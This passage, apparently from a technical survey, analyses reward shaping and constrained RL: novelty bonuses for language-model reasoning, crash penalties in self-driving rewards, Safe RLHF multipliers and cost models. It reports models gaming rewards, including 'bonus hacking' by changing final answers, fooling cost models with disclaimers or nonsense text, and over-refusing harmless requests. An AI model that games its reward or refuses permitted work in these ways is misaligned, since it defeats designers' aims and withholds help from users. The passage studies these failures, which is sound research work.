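A bonus for novelty helps only if the new place is worth knowing about. Burda and colleagues described a well-known counterexample in 2018, the "noisy TV". An agent in a maze earns a bonus whenever it fails to predict what it will see next. The bonus fades in the corridors as the agent's predictions improve, but a television that changes channels at random never becomes predictable, so the agent stays in front of it. Lidayan and colleagues reproduced the effect in a row of eight places, with the television near the start and the environment reward at the far end. When the bonus was at least 2 points per unit of prediction error, the agent reliably learned to stay at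 the television and collected almost no environment reward.

Burda and colleagues instead based the bonus on how unfamiliar the current scene looks. The bonus for watching a television with only a few channels then soon shrinks, because the pictures become familiar. A television with endless different pictures would still keep the agent watching. Basing the bonus on visit counts does not solve this, because each new picture has a count of zero.

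Even without outside tools or a source of random images such as a television, a language model working on a mathematics problem can generate endless new text. The risk that it will earn bonuses for useless novelty therefore depends on what the designers count as new.

### Counting final answers

Song, Kempe and Munos (2025), in *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*, base their bonus on counts of final answers. They first measured how ordinary GRPO training narrows the output of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen-2.5-7B-Base, comparing all the answers sampled during training with an equal number from the same model before training. The model in training solved questions faster at first but ended up solving fewer than the original model. It also gave fewer different answers to questions it had never solved. Because those questions had given it no training signal, Song and colleagues conclude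 that the loss of variety spread from the questions it had learned to answer.

They also found that final answers are few enough to count. Even with many samples, the original models gave fewer than 50 different answers per question on average. The bonus for an answer is

b = min(1, √(1/N))

where N is the number of times training has sampled that answer to that question. A first appearance earns 1, and the bonus falls to 0.5 at N = 4 and 0.1 at N = 100. The formula comes from methods for choosing among slot machines with unknown payouts. The error in an estimated payout shrinks roughly as 1/√N, so the bonus allows for how much better a machine might be than it has looked so far.

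Song and colleagues use a theoretical result to support counting answers. They consider K slot machines, which represent derivations, that lead to only m different outcomes, which represent final answers. If a learner can't apply what it learns from one machine to others with the same outcome, its losses can grow in proportion to K. If it can identify every machine that leads to an outcome after seeing that outcome once, its losses over T rounds grow no faster than √(mT log T), however large K is. A language model probably falls between these two cases, because training on one derivation affects some of the others.

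### When a new mistake beats a correct answer

Suppose the designers add this bonus, with weight w, to an environment reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

| Answer | Bonus before weighting | Composite reward, w = 2 | Composite reward, w = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, first time | 1 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| Wrong, N = 4 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.25 |
| Correct, N = 100 | 0.1 | 1.2 | 1.05 |

With a bonus weight of 2, a new wrong answer earns a higher reward than a correct answer that has come up more than four times. With a weight of 1 or less, this can't happen, because a wrong answer earns at most 1 and a correct one always earns more than 1.

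Even the larger weight does limited harm when a question has few possible answers. A wrong answer's reward falls to 1.0 by its fourth sample, which is less than the reward for a correct answer. If a question has 50 possible answers, the 49 wrong ones all reach that point after about 196 samples, or 25 passes through the data with eight samples per pass. But if the task is to write a poem and every new poem counts as a new answer, the model can keep getting the bonus indefinitely.

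The training program records the count N, but the text given to the model doesn't include it. With a weight of 2, the same wrong answer to the same prompt earns 2.0 the first time and 0.2 the hundredth time, so the objective shifts during training. Song and colleagues point out that a model could score well on this objective by repeating the answer with the lowest count throughout a batch, then switching to another. It would cover many answers over the whole run but show no variety within a batch.

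### Blocking the cheapest way to be new

Song and colleagues add the bonus to the advantage, after GRPO has centred and rescaled the environment rewards. They use a weight of 0.1 for Llama and 0.2 for Qwen, with eight answers per question. If only one of the eight is correct, its advantage is about 2.65 and each wrong answer's is about −0.38. A weighted bonus of 0.2 raises a first-time wrong answer to −0.18, so training still discourages it. When more answers are correct, the wrong ones have an even lower advantage before the bonus. The bonus can therefore make a wrong answer's advantage positive only when all eight are wrong.

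When all eight answers are wrong, the GRPO advantages are zero and only the bonus and a weak KL penalty (coefficient 0.001) remain. Exploration matters most on these questions, but there is no environment reward to outweigh the bonus for useless answers that happen to be new.

The easiest way for a model to get a novelty bonus is to keep the same reasoning and change only the final number, to 17, then 18, then 19. To prevent such "bonus hacking", Song and colleagues leave the final answer out of the policy update. The bonus can then make the reasoning before a rare answer more likely, but it does not directly affect the answer's tokens. They describe this mask only briefly and report no run without it, so its contribution is unknown. It may also leave a loophole, because a model can write "so the total must be 18" at the end of its reasoning, where the update still applies.

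### More questions solved in training, mixed results on tests

Song and colleagues trained models on either the 7,500 training questions from MATH, a set of competition problems, or 3,840 harder questions from the DAPO collection. They tested on other competition problems and repeated each experiment three times. The plain bonus consistently increased the number of training questions the models solved. The table gives the percentage of test questions solved in a single attempt, at the best point in training.

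| Model and training data | GRPO | Plain bonus | Bonus minus a constant | Penalty for repeats in a batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, MATH | 23.1 | 23.6 | 24.2 | 24.1 |
| Llama, DAPO | 21.8 | 21.4 | 24.3 | 22.9 |
| Qwen, MATH | 38.5 | 37.9 | 39.5 | 39.0 |
| Qwen, DAPO | 40.3 | 39.7 | 41.9 | 41.3 |

The plain bonus did slightly worse than GRPO in three of the four settings. Song and colleagues suspect that the slot-machine formula fits the task badly. A slot machine needs many pulls because its payouts vary, but a wrong answer to a mathematics question is wrong every time. One sample is enough to show that the answer is wrong, yet the formula still gives a bonus for sampling it a second and third time.

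Subtracting a constant from the bonus gave better results. With a constant of 0.5, an answer gains if N is below 4 and loses if N is above 4. On MATH, the researchers set the constant to 1, so the term is never positive and only penalises repetition. This version had the best single-attempt score in all four settings, beating GRPO by 1.0 to 2.5 points. The researchers switch the term off when all eight answers are correct, because the GRPO advantages are then zero and the term would push the model away from the right answer for being familiar.

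The method in the last column ignores history and penalises each answer according to how many others in the same batch match it. On unsolved questions, models trained with this batch penalty gave 5.4 different answers in a batch of eight, compared with 4.8 for GRPO and 4.9 for the bonus minus a constant. In three of the four settings, they also had the highest share of test questions solved at least once in 32 attempts at the end of training. Designers who want the finished model to give varied answers may therefore get better results by rewarding variety within a batch than by rewarding novelty over the whole run.

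The researchers also trained on questions that the original model had failed in all 512 attempts (996 questions for Llama). Exploration helped even more on these questions during training, but none of the methods, including GRPO, meaningfully improved test results.

### Keeping the bonus below the environment reward

Dai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *CDE*, first tried to count patterns of reasoning. They turned each response into a numerical summary and sorted the summaries into bins, but most responses landed in the same few bins or next to them. They then switched to a bonus B for surprise, the average over a response's tokens of minus the log of the probability the model gave each token. This needs no record of the past, and a response earns less as training makes it more probable. But nonsense is also improbable, so Dai and colleagues cap the bonus relative to the environment reward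 r:

composite reward = r + ω × min(|r|/κ, αB)

where ω is the weight, κ sets the cap and α scales the surprise. With invented values of ω = 1 and κ = 4, a correct answer worth 1 can reach 1.25, and a wrong answer worth −1 can rise only to −0.75. If wrong answers score 0, the cap is also 0 and only correct answers can earn a bonus.

The cap keeps the reward for a wrong answer negative, but the answer's advantage can still be positive. If four wrong answers have composite rewards of −0.95, −0.95, −0.75 and −0.75, GRPO rescales these to −1, −1, +1 and +1. Training then encourages the two more surprising wrong answers as strongly as it would encourage correct answers in a group where half the answers were correct.

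In tests with Qwen3-4B-Base, the average score on four mathematics benchmarks was 48.2 with GRPO alone and the same with the capped bonus at a constant weight. The best of several versions that reduced the bonus's weight during training scored 50.6. Under plain GRPO, the model gradually became as confident in its wrong answers as in its right ones. With the bonus, it stayed less confident in its wrong answers, because a confident mistake earns the smallest bonus.

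*Count Counts* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) estimates counts for the text itself. Each time a stretch of text comes up, the program flips a coin, records +1 or −1, and trains a second network to predict the result. If the text has come up once, the best prediction is the flip itself, whose square is 1. If it has come up 100 times, the best prediction is the average of 100 flips, whose square is about 1/100 on average. The squared prediction therefore estimates 1/N for text that has come up N times, and similar texts get similar estimates without a table of counts. The program flips 20 coins at a time to make the estimate steadier.

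The network gave high novelty scores to new lines of reasoning and technical terms, but also to Python code and its supposed output. The model could not run code in this task, so the code closely resembles the noisy TV. Zhang and colleagues therefore keep only the 30% of tokens with the highest scores, drop isolated ones, and remove code, meaningless repetition and rare characters.

They also limit the bonus so that it can increase a positive GRPO advantage or shrink a negative one by at most half. For example, +1 can become 1.5 and −1 can become −0.5. An advantage of 0 stays at 0, so the bonus has no effect when every answer to a question is wrong, whereas in Song and colleagues' method it then provides nearly all of the signal.

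With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks rose from 40.5% under GRPO alone to 42.2% with the bonus. Without the filter for code and other noise, it fell to 38.9%, so limiting the size of the bonus did not make up for rewarding the wrong kind of novelty. Without the other two filters, it was 41.2%. The method also improved Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's accuracy at writing database queries, from 60.7% to 63.0% on the benchmark it had trained for and from 74.7% to 78.0% on another.

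### Charging more for repeated mistakes

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Past Is Not Past*, penalise old mistakes and pay nothing for new answers. For each question, their program keeps a record of wrong responses and groups those that seem to share a line of reasoning. It judges similarity by the scores that the later layers of the model give to the first token of the final answer. A response in a group of n mistakes loses

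min(α log(n + 1), β)

With α = 0.1 and β = 0.2, the settings for two of the paper's three models, a mistake in a group of two receives a penalty of 0.11, and the penalty reaches its cap of 0.2 in a group of seven. The model gives 16 answers per question on each pass, and the first pass only records them. A common mistake may therefore already be at the cap when the penalties begin, and any mistake at the cap receives the same penalty however frequent it is.

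Correct answers never lose reward, even if a fault in the grouping penalises some wrong answers more than others, so a wrong answer can't earn more than a correct one. Under the formula for the ideal policy in the first section, lowering the reward of wrong answers moves probability to all the others, including the correct ones. Liu and colleagues prove a similar result, that the penalty does not reduce the expected environment reward.

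On five mathematics benchmarks, models trained with the method solved more questions in one attempt than models trained with DAPO, a refinement of GRPO. The average share solved was 52.5%, against 46.6% with DAPO, for Qwen3-1.7B, 56.5% against 55.6% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and 66.7% against 63.1% for Qwen3-8B. The paper's headline gain of 4.13 points is measured against Qwen3-1.7B before any of this training, when it scored 48.4%, higher than after DAPO. The largest gain in the share solved at least once in 128 attempts, 4.37 points for Qwen3-8B, is measured against DAPO.

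The grouping seems to matter. When the researchers put all mistakes on a question into one group, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 55.1%, slightly below DAPO. But their original grouping was fairly rough, and agreed with labels from another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, on 61% of pairs of responses.

### Making past experience part of the state

The theorem of Ng and colleagues covers potentials that depend on the current state. A count depends on everything that happened earlier in training, so it needs a potential φ(h), where h is the whole history of states, actions and rewards. The bonus at step t is then

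γφ(h at step t) − φ(h at step t − 1)

Forbes and colleagues (2024) extended the theory to such potentials. Lidayan and colleagues describe the method as preserving the best policy by changing the potential at the last step of each episode to cancel all the episode's earlier bonuses. They object that what an agent has learned is still valuable after the episode ends. Such a bonus would also have no effect on a language model that receives a single advantage per response, as with any potential that ends at zero.

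Lidayan and colleagues instead treat the agent's knowledge as part of the state. In a Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process, or BAMDP, a state is the agent's current situation plus its full history. A wrong answer at N = 1 and the same answer at N = 100 then occur in different states, so the rule for rewarding them no longer changes over time. A learning algorithm is a policy in this enlarged problem, because it chooses each action based on the history so far.

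Their main theorem covers systems that train a learning algorithm over many tasks drawn from a known distribution. A shaping term is guaranteed to leave the best algorithm unchanged in every such problem if and only if it is a change in some potential φ(h). The proof assumes that the history the algorithm sees excludes the bonuses, which would otherwise count as evidence about the task. In fixed-length tasks, the potential must also be zero at the end.

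They tested this with two levers, in random order, that gave a reward 10% and 90% of the time. The algorithm had ten pulls per task. Early in training it switched levers too often, so the researchers set the potential to the number of times it had pulled whichever lever gave a reward first. The algorithm then learned faster and still reached the best strategy. When they gave it this number directly as a bonus, it never reached the best strategy. If the worse lever happened to give a reward first, the bonus made it worthwhile to keep pulling that lever.

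Language-model training usually keeps the learning algorithm fixed and changes only the policy. For this case, Lidayan and colleagues prove a weaker guarantee, which holds if φ never falls during training and has an upper bound. For any margin ε, after some point in training, a policy that maximises the composite reward earns within ε of the best possible environment reward. This is because the bonuses within an episode add up to the change in φ, and under these conditions the rises in φ eventually become too small to make up for a loss of more than ε in environment reward. The proof assumes episodes of equal length, so an episode that stops early must receive the remaining bonuses at its last step.

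In one test, 1 of 100 levers gave 10 points, and φ was the number of different levers the agent had tried. The agent tried more levers than it did without a bonus and still settled on the right one. A bonus for varied recent choices made it switch back and forth between levers throughout training.

Mountain Car is a harder test. A car in a valley must first back up one slope to gain enough speed to climb the other, and it loses 1 point per step until it reaches the goal. Lidayan and colleagues compared three ways to reward distance from the bottom of the valley:

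| Shaping term | Result |
|---|---|
| Current distance, paid directly | The car explored further early on, then learned to avoid the goal and keep collecting the bonus |
| Change in current distance | The best policy stayed the same, but learning did not speed up |
| Change in a smoothed record of the greatest distance so far | The car learned to reach the goal sooner |

Rolling back downhill reduces the car's current distance but not its record distance, so the last version does not penalise the car for rolling back to gather speed. The record is also limited, because the valley has a finite width.

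### Whether any language-model method qualifies

When γ is 1, as it usually is for language models, any bonus that is never negative equals the change in a potential, which is the total bonus given so far. This total never falls, and the bonus's effect depends on whether the total has an upper limit.

The total bonus an answer can receive under Song and colleagues' plain scheme has no upper limit. It reaches about 18.6 after 100 appearances and about 199 after 10,000. Each successive bonus is smaller, so the bonus may still fade when there are few possible answers, but the theorem does not cover this scheme. Subtracting a constant breaks the theorem's other condition, because the total then falls whenever a familiar answer appears. Zhang and colleagues rescale novelty within each group, so the most unusual response can keep receiving a bonus even when all the responses have become familiar.

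Dai and colleagues' most successful version switches the bonus off partway through training. This limits the total bonus, but only trivially, because the environment reward is all that remains afterwards. Liu and colleagues' penalties have no limit on their total. Their method protects correct answers by never penalising them, rather than by using a potential.

A bonus given only for the first appearance of each answer would have a limited total, at most 50 for a question with 50 possible answers. Lidayan and colleagues tested this form with levers, but not with a language model. A proof for language models would also have to account for how GRPO rescales rewards, which their theorem does not cover.

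The guarantee also sets no limit on how long it takes to apply, and training may end first. Song and colleagues' runs on MATH used 700 updates with 256 questions each, which comes to about 190 answers per question. If these were spread evenly over 50 possible answers, each would be sampled about four times, and the plain bonus would still be half its original size.

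## Penalties for harm in self-driving and in a chat model

Even with a penalty for harm, training favours a harmful action if the action gains more from the other reward terms than it loses to the penalty. Self-driving is a clear example because the benefit is a finished trip, the harm is a crash, and the car can avoid the risk by staying parked.

### The crash rate implied by a penalty

Suppose a car earns S points for finishing a trip, 0 for staying parked and −C for crashing. If it crashes on a fraction q of its trips, driving earns (1 − q)S − qC on average. This beats staying parked as long as

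q < S / (S + C)

With S = 10 and C = 90, the penalty is nine times the reward, but the threshold is still 0.1, or one crash in ten trips, because the 90 points from nine finished trips offset one crash. The designers would need a penalty of about 10 million points to lower the threshold to one crash in a million trips.

Other reward terms also change the threshold. If the designers add a bonus of 5 points per finished trip for keeping to the lane, S becomes 15 and the threshold rises to one crash in seven trips, even though the crash penalty is unchanged.

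A penalty can also be too small to make parking worthwhile. Suppose the car earns its 10 points gradually, as it covers the distance, and loses 3 points if it crashes. A car that crashes halfway earns 5 points and loses 3, so it ends with 2, while a parked car gets 0. Driving therefore scores higher than parking even if the car is certain to crash halfway.

### What published driving rewards accept

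In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) looked for such faults in 19 publications on reinforcement learning for self-driving. They studied ten closely, usually with their authors' help. For nine of the ten, they could calculate the total reward for a drive that crashes halfway and for a car that stays parked. Seven of the nine reward functions gave the crashing drive the higher total.

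For each of the nine, they also calculated the crash rate at which driving and parking score the same, and converted it into kilometres per crash. In the example with S = 10 and C = 90, that rate is one crash for every nine full trips and one half trip. If a full trip is 10 km long, driving scores higher than parking as long as the car averages more than 95 km per crash.

Even the strictest of the nine reward functions would allow a car to crash 2,000 times as often as Americans aged 16 and 17 who drive while over the legal alcohol limit. The comparison is rough because it accounts for alcohol by multiplying the age group's ordinary crash rate by 37, but even a large error would not close the gap. One of the nine tasks was a racing video game, which Knox and colleagues say should not be judged by real-world standards.

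The cars may crash less often than the accepted crash rate. A policy scores higher if it crashes less, so a car that can easily avoid crashes will learn to do so. The accepted rate matters when being safer means losing reward elsewhere, for example when the car must choose between driving through fog and waiting.

One reason for lenient penalties is that a heavy penalty can stop a policy from learning early in training. If a car crashes on most of its early trips, staying parked may earn it the most reward, and then it never improves. Knox and colleagues suggest starting from a better policy, or starting with a small crash penalty and raising it to its true value as the driving improves, though the designers would still have to decide what that value is.

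### Eight tests for a reward

Knox and colleagues turned their findings into eight tests that designers can apply to a reward function. Failing any of the first four reveals a fault in the reward, and failing any of the last four is a reason to examine it more closely.

| Test | Finding or example from self-driving |
|---|---|
| Does the reward favour certain methods as well as good outcomes? | 13 of the 19 publications clearly did this, for example by penalising lane changes |
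| Does it rank outcomes as people would? | 7 of 9 ranked a crash above staying parked |
| How much risk does it accept? | All 9 accepted more than the drunk teenagers' crash rate |
| Do trained policies exploit a loophole? | Racing cars stayed in the centre of the track, which earned reward but was not the fastest line |
| Does it leave out an outcome that matters? | A reward for progress alone ignores passengers' comfort |
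| Does it count an outcome twice? | A crash penalty and a charge for repairs both cover damage to the car |
| Did the designers adjust it until training gave good results? | All 8 teams that described their process had done so |
| Does the publication describe the task and reward in full? | Only 1 of the 10 studied closely did |

Designers can run the test of accepted risk before training because it needs only arithmetic. They score a safe default, a risky action that succeeds and the same action when it fails, and calculate the failure rate at which the risky action's expected score equals the default's. They can then ask whether that rate is defensible.

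Adjusting weights by trial and error is risky because the result depends on the training method and on how long each trial lasts. A penalty that produces good driving after a short run may produce different behaviour after a longer one. In *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024) still list the problem of combining objectives among the limitations of the driving rewards they reviewed.

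### A limit instead of a price

Designers may find it easier to say how much harm they will tolerate than how many points it is worth. In constrained optimisation, they set a limit d and look for the policy with

the highest average reward, subject to average cost ≤ d

where cost measures the harm. Take a chat model with two ways of answering. Policy A has a helpfulness of 10 and a cost of 4, policy B has a helpfulness of 6 and a cost of 0, and the limit is 1. With a fixed weight λ on the cost, A scores 10 − 4λ and B scores 6. If λ is below 1, A wins and breaks the limit. If λ is above 1, B wins and leaves the whole allowance unused.

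A model that answers like A a quarter of the time and like B otherwise is more helpful than B and stays within the limit, with an average helpfulness of 7 and an average cost of 1. No fixed weight makes this mixture the single best option. At λ = 1, A, B and every mixture of them score 6.

The usual solution is to let the weight change during training. The weight is then called a Lagrange multiplier, the same device that made the probabilities sum to 1 in the derivation of the KL-penalty optimum. After each update to the policy, the program sets

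new λ = old λ + α × (average cost − d)

and replaces any negative result with 0. The step size α controls how fast λ changes. With α = 0.1 and a starting value of 0.95, and with training that always finds the best policy for the current λ, the example runs as follows.

| Update | λ | Best policy | Cost minus limit | Next λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | A | +3 | 1.25 |
| 2 | 1.25 | B | −1 | 1.15 |
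| 3 | 1.15 | B | −1 | 1.05 |
| 4 | 1.05 | B | −1 | 0.95 |

After four updates, λ is back at 0.95 and the cycle repeats. Over a cycle, the model uses A a quarter of the time, with an average cost of 1 and an average helpfulness of 7, the same as the best mixture. But at any moment it uses only A or only B. If the designers stop training after the first update, they release a model with a cost of 4.

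The multiplier fluctuates around 1, the value implied by the cost limit. Raising the limit from 1 to 2 would allow A half of the time and raise helpfulness from 7 to 8, so one more unit of cost allows one more point of helpfulness.

### How a KL penalty softens the jump

A KL penalty, which lowers the reward as the model moves away from a reference model, makes the switch between A and B gradual instead of sudden. If the reference model uses A and B equally often, the formula in the first section gives the odds of A against B as exp((4 − 4λ)/β), where β is the strength of the KL penalty. At β = 1, A's share falls from 90% to 10% as λ rises from about 0.45 to 1.55. At β = 0.1, the same fall happens between about 0.95 and 1.05.

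With the KL penalty, a fixed weight can produce the best mixture. At β = 1, a weight of about 1.27 makes the model use A a quarter of the time. But the designers would have to know this weight in advance, and it changes with the reference model, the prompts and β. An adaptive multiplier, λ, can find it during training. In this example, with a step size of 0.1, λ settles at about 1.27 when β is 1. When β is 0.1, the model's use of A changes so sharply with λ that λ keeps oscillating unless the step size is below about 0.067.

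### Safe RLHF

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare responses, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model is trained on the reward model's scores. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) added a limit on harm to this method. They started from Alpaca-7B, a chat model that gave harmful responses to 53% of their test prompts.

Annotators judged helpfulness and harm separately. If a user asks how to become a serial killer, a detailed answer ranks higher for helpfulness and a refusal ranks higher for harmlessness. Annotators agreed with one another on 69.0% of helpfulness judgements and 66.5% of safety judgements, compared with 61.7% when they gave a single overall preference.

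Dai and colleagues trained a reward model on the helpfulness rankings. They trained a second model, the cost model, on the harmlessness rankings and on labels that marked each response as safe or unsafe. The labels set the zero point of the cost, so harmful responses should score above 0 and harmless ones below. Dai and colleagues wanted every response to have a cost of at most 0. Reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee this, so they limited the average cost instead, to 0 in the first of three rounds of training and to −3 in the other two.

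Their multiplier follows the rule

ln(new λ) = ln(old λ) + α × old λ × (average cost − limit)

The logarithm keeps λ above 0. Suppose the limit is −3, α is 0.04 (the setting for the later rounds) and λ is 1. An average cost of 1 exceeds the limit by 4 and raises λ to about 1.17, while an average cost of −5 lowers λ to about 0.92. The program estimates the average cost from recent responses. It also divides the combined training signal by 1 + λ, so when λ is 9, the cost gets 90% of the weight and helpfulness 10%, without making the updates larger.

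After three rounds, the share of harmful responses fell from 53.08% to 2.45%, and human judges and GPT-4 rated the final model as more helpful than Alpaca-7B. The multiplier was only one of several changes. Each round also used new human judgements and newly trained reward and cost models, and from the second round the researchers added prompts from successful attacks.

In a separate experiment, Dai and colleagues compared the multiplier with fixed weights. They trained models on the reward minus ν times the cost, using seven fixed values of ν, and asked GPT-4 to compare the models' responses with Alpaca-7B's.

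| Fixed weight ν | Outcome |
|---|---|
| 0.01 and 0.5 | Raised helpfulness at the expense of harmlessness |
| 1 and 2 | More balanced, but with smaller gains than Safe RLHF |
| 5, 10 and 100 | Raised harmlessness at the expense of helpfulness |

They call the fixed-weight method "reward shaping" and cite Ng, Harada and Russell, who showed that potential-based shaping leaves the optimal policy unchanged. A penalty for harm is not shaping of this kind, because it is supposed to change which policy is best.

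The experiment shows that finding a good weight by hand is difficult, but it is weaker evidence that a changing weight gives a better final model. If the multiplier λ settles at some value, then by the KL formula, training with that value from the start has the same ideal policy. A weight of 1.5 or 3, which the researchers did not test, might have done as well as Safe RLHF. But changing λ during training might itself help, for instance by reducing harm early on and improving helpfulness afterwards.

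Later work still uses this design. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies it to a very small language model and caps the multiplier. A cap stops the penalty from growing indefinitely, but it can also let the model keep exceeding the limit. If λ could not exceed 0.8 in the example above, the model would use A permanently. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) applies the trade-off between reward and cost while the model writes its response, without changing the model's parameters.

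### A multiplier that keeps swinging

The mathematical case for multipliers is strongest when training can choose any mixture of responses. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) explains that a real language model can represent only some policies, which makes the problem harder, so practical methods alternate between rough improvements to the policy and small changes to the multiplier. The "last iterate" in the title is the policy at the end of training, which is the one people use. A guarantee about the average of all the policies during training, like the average over the four updates above, does not cover that final policy.

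Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, object to adaptive multipliers for this reason. They say the method makes training unstable and point out that nobody can average the parameters of large models to recover the promised mixture. Their alternative is a fixed weight on the part of the average cost that exceeds the limit:

average reward − λ × max(0, average cost − d)

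In the example, this penalty makes the quarter mixture win, which an ordinary fixed weight can't do. With λ = 2, the quarter mixture scores 7, B scores 6 and A scores 10 − 2 × 3 = 4. Any weight above 1 gives the same winner, so the designers only need to choose one that is large enough.

Pandit and colleagues prove that the best policy exceeds the limit by at most ε if the penalty weight λ is at least the largest possible reward divided by ε. With rewards of up to 10 and a tolerance of 0.1, the weight must be at least 100. They use a moderate weight chosen by experiment, so their trained models may not meet the proof's condition. The penalty switches on when the average cost rises above the limit and off when it falls below, so training may still oscillate.

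People compared the new model's responses with Safe RLHF's on 1,172 prompts. For harmlessness, they preferred the new model's response in 677 cases and Safe RLHF's in 455. For helpfulness, the split was 602 to 503. However, Pandit and colleagues had replaced the cost model as well as the multiplier, so these results do not show which change helped.

### Safe on average

Limiting the average cost lets very safe responses offset harmful ones. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) call this "safety compensation" in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*. In their example, one response has a cost of −10 and another a cost of 5. The average is −2.5, which satisfies a limit of 0, but the second response is harmful. Lowering the limit to −3, as in the later rounds of Safe RLHF, would still allow a pair with costs of −10 and 4.

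When they applied Safe RLHF to Llama3.2-3B, the average cost was −6.92, well below 0, but 23% of the responses still had a cost above 0. They then changed the penalty to max(0, cost) for each response, so that especially safe responses could not offset unsafe ones. The multiplier on this penalty only rises, up to a maximum.

| Starting model and method | Average cost | Safe according to the cost model | Safe according to GPT-4 |
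|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B, Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.6% | 51.2% |
| Alpaca-7B, penalty per response | −13.85 | 96.1% | 72.0% |
| Llama3.2-3B, Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 76.7% | 45.9% |
| Llama3.2-3B, penalty per response | −12.43 | 91.5% | 68.6% |

The models with a per-response penalty were also more helpful according to the reward model. The method makes harmful responses rarer but does not rule them out, and Peng and colleagues aim for safety on nearly all prompts. Pandit and colleagues kept the limit on the average because they expected a strict limit on every response to make training brittle.

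Safe RLHF also does not formally guarantee that the finished model meets even the average limit. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) presents a method that guarantees this with high probability.

### A cost model that the policy can fool

All these methods limit the measured cost, which may differ from the actual harm. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) describes reward hacking against learned reward models, and a cost model learned from human judgements can be hacked in the same way. Peng and colleagues had to scale their training signals carefully, partly to keep the chat model from producing meaningless text that scores well on both the reward model and the cost model.

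An adaptive multiplier can make this worse. Suppose policy A learns to add a disclaimer that lowers its measured cost from 4 to 0.5 without reducing the actual harm. The measured cost is now below the limit of 1, so the multiplier falls towards 0 and training puts nearly all its weight on helpfulness. Safe RLHF offers some protection by collecting new human judgements and retraining the cost model in each round, because people can label the responses as harmful despite the disclaimer.

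In the table above, GPT-4 rated far fewer responses safe than the cost model did. This is consistent with policies exploiting the cost model, but most of the prompts in GPT-4's evaluation came from other datasets, and GPT-4 also rated fewer of the untrained Alpaca-7B's responses safe (24%, compared with the cost model's 44%).

A cost model can also overstate harm. Pandit and colleagues found that Safe RLHF's cost model reacted to words such as "dangerous" and "unethical". It gave an unsafe score to a reply that told a novelist to call a locksmith. They trace part of the problem to ranking. If annotators compare two harmless responses, the model learns to give one of them a higher cost, and enough comparisons can push a safe response's cost above 0, into the unsafe range. Their own cost model learns only from labels that mark responses as safe or unsafe.

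### Refusing harmless requests

A model can easily stay within a limit on harm by refusing requests, because the limit does not require it to be useful. Suppose a harmless recipe has a cost of −2 and a refusal to give it has a cost of −10. With λ = 1, the cost term favours the refusal by 8 points, so the refusal scores higher even if the recipe is 6 points more helpful. Penalising max(0, cost) instead removes this incentive, because both responses then have a penalty of 0.

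Pandit and colleagues tested for over-refusal, which is the refusal of harmless requests. They used XSTest, whose 450 prompts mix harmful requests with harmless ones that sound alarming. Human judges found that Safe RLHF correctly answered 221 of the harmless prompts and the new model 225, so the new method made little difference to over-refusal. Safe RLHF's cost model classified only 18 of the same Safe RLHF responses to harmless prompts as correct. The policy trained with this cost model still answered many harmless prompts, though it might have been expected to refuse nearly everything.

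*Every Sample Counts* (2026) treats over-refusal as a second kind of harm with its own limit. It sets a minimum probability of refusal for each unsafe prompt and a maximum for each safe one, so good behaviour on one prompt can't make up for bad behaviour on another. The method uses supervised training on example responses instead of reinforcement learning.

Other researchers have changed the reward itself. Kim and Kumar (2026), in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, argue that models often decide to refuse before they have considered what a request means. They wanted a model to explore harmful interpretations in its private reasoning and then give a safe answer. For harmful prompts, they first used the sum

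min(harmfulness of the reasoning, 0.3) + safety of the answer

and gave the total to every token. Harmless prompts had a separate reward for helpfulness. The answers to harmful prompts soon became about as safe as they would get, but the reasoning grew more and more harmful. This spread to harmless prompts, where the answers became less helpful.

GRPO's rescaling helps explain this, because it can turn a small difference in reward into a large advantage. Once all the answers in a group are equally safe, their rewards differ only because of the reasoning. Kim and Kumar then scored the reasoning and the answer separately and applied each score only to its own tokens. Their 1.5-billion-parameter model balanced safety and over-refusal better than the other open models of its size and class that they tested.

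OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes a reward that penalises unsafe responses according to their severity and gives credit for indirect help, such as a safe alternative to what the user asked for, so a flat refusal scores lower than a safe and partly useful response. OpenAI reports that GPT-5, trained this way, was more helpful than its earlier model o3 and safer on requests with both harmless and harmful uses. The method returns to penalising harm within the reward, but with finer distinctions between responses.

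### Penalties derived from a limit, with fixed weights

Some systems start from a limit and end up with a fixed penalty. *Towards Reliable, Generalizable, and Specific In-Context Knowledge Editing via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) presents MO-IKE, which updates facts in a language model's answers without retraining the model. A small second model, the retriever, picks examples to put in the prompt. In one test, the examples should change the language model's answer about which language Ivan Ivanov-Vano spoke from Russian to French. The answer should also be French when the question is reworded, but the answer for Vladimir Smirnov should still be Russian.

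An earlier system, DR-IKE, rewarded only successful edits. Its retriever learned to drop the examples that protect other facts, and the language model then changed Smirnov's language as well. Wang and colleagues therefore wrote the task as a constrained problem: maximise successful edits, with limits on failures to handle rewording and on damage to other facts. The reward they derived is

R = edit success − λ₁ × rewording failure − λ₂ × damage to another fact

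where each quantity is 0 or 1 and both weights stay fixed at 1. The limits are constants in the derivation, so they disappear from the reward, and training never checks whether the retriever meets them. Wang and colleagues state this openly: they "do not solve a constrained program". With both weights at 1, the reward equals the number of tests passed out of three, minus 2. A successful edit that damages another fact scores the same as a failed edit that leaves it intact, provided the reworded question gets the right answer in both cases.

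The table gives the percentage of tests passed with Llama-3.2-3B.

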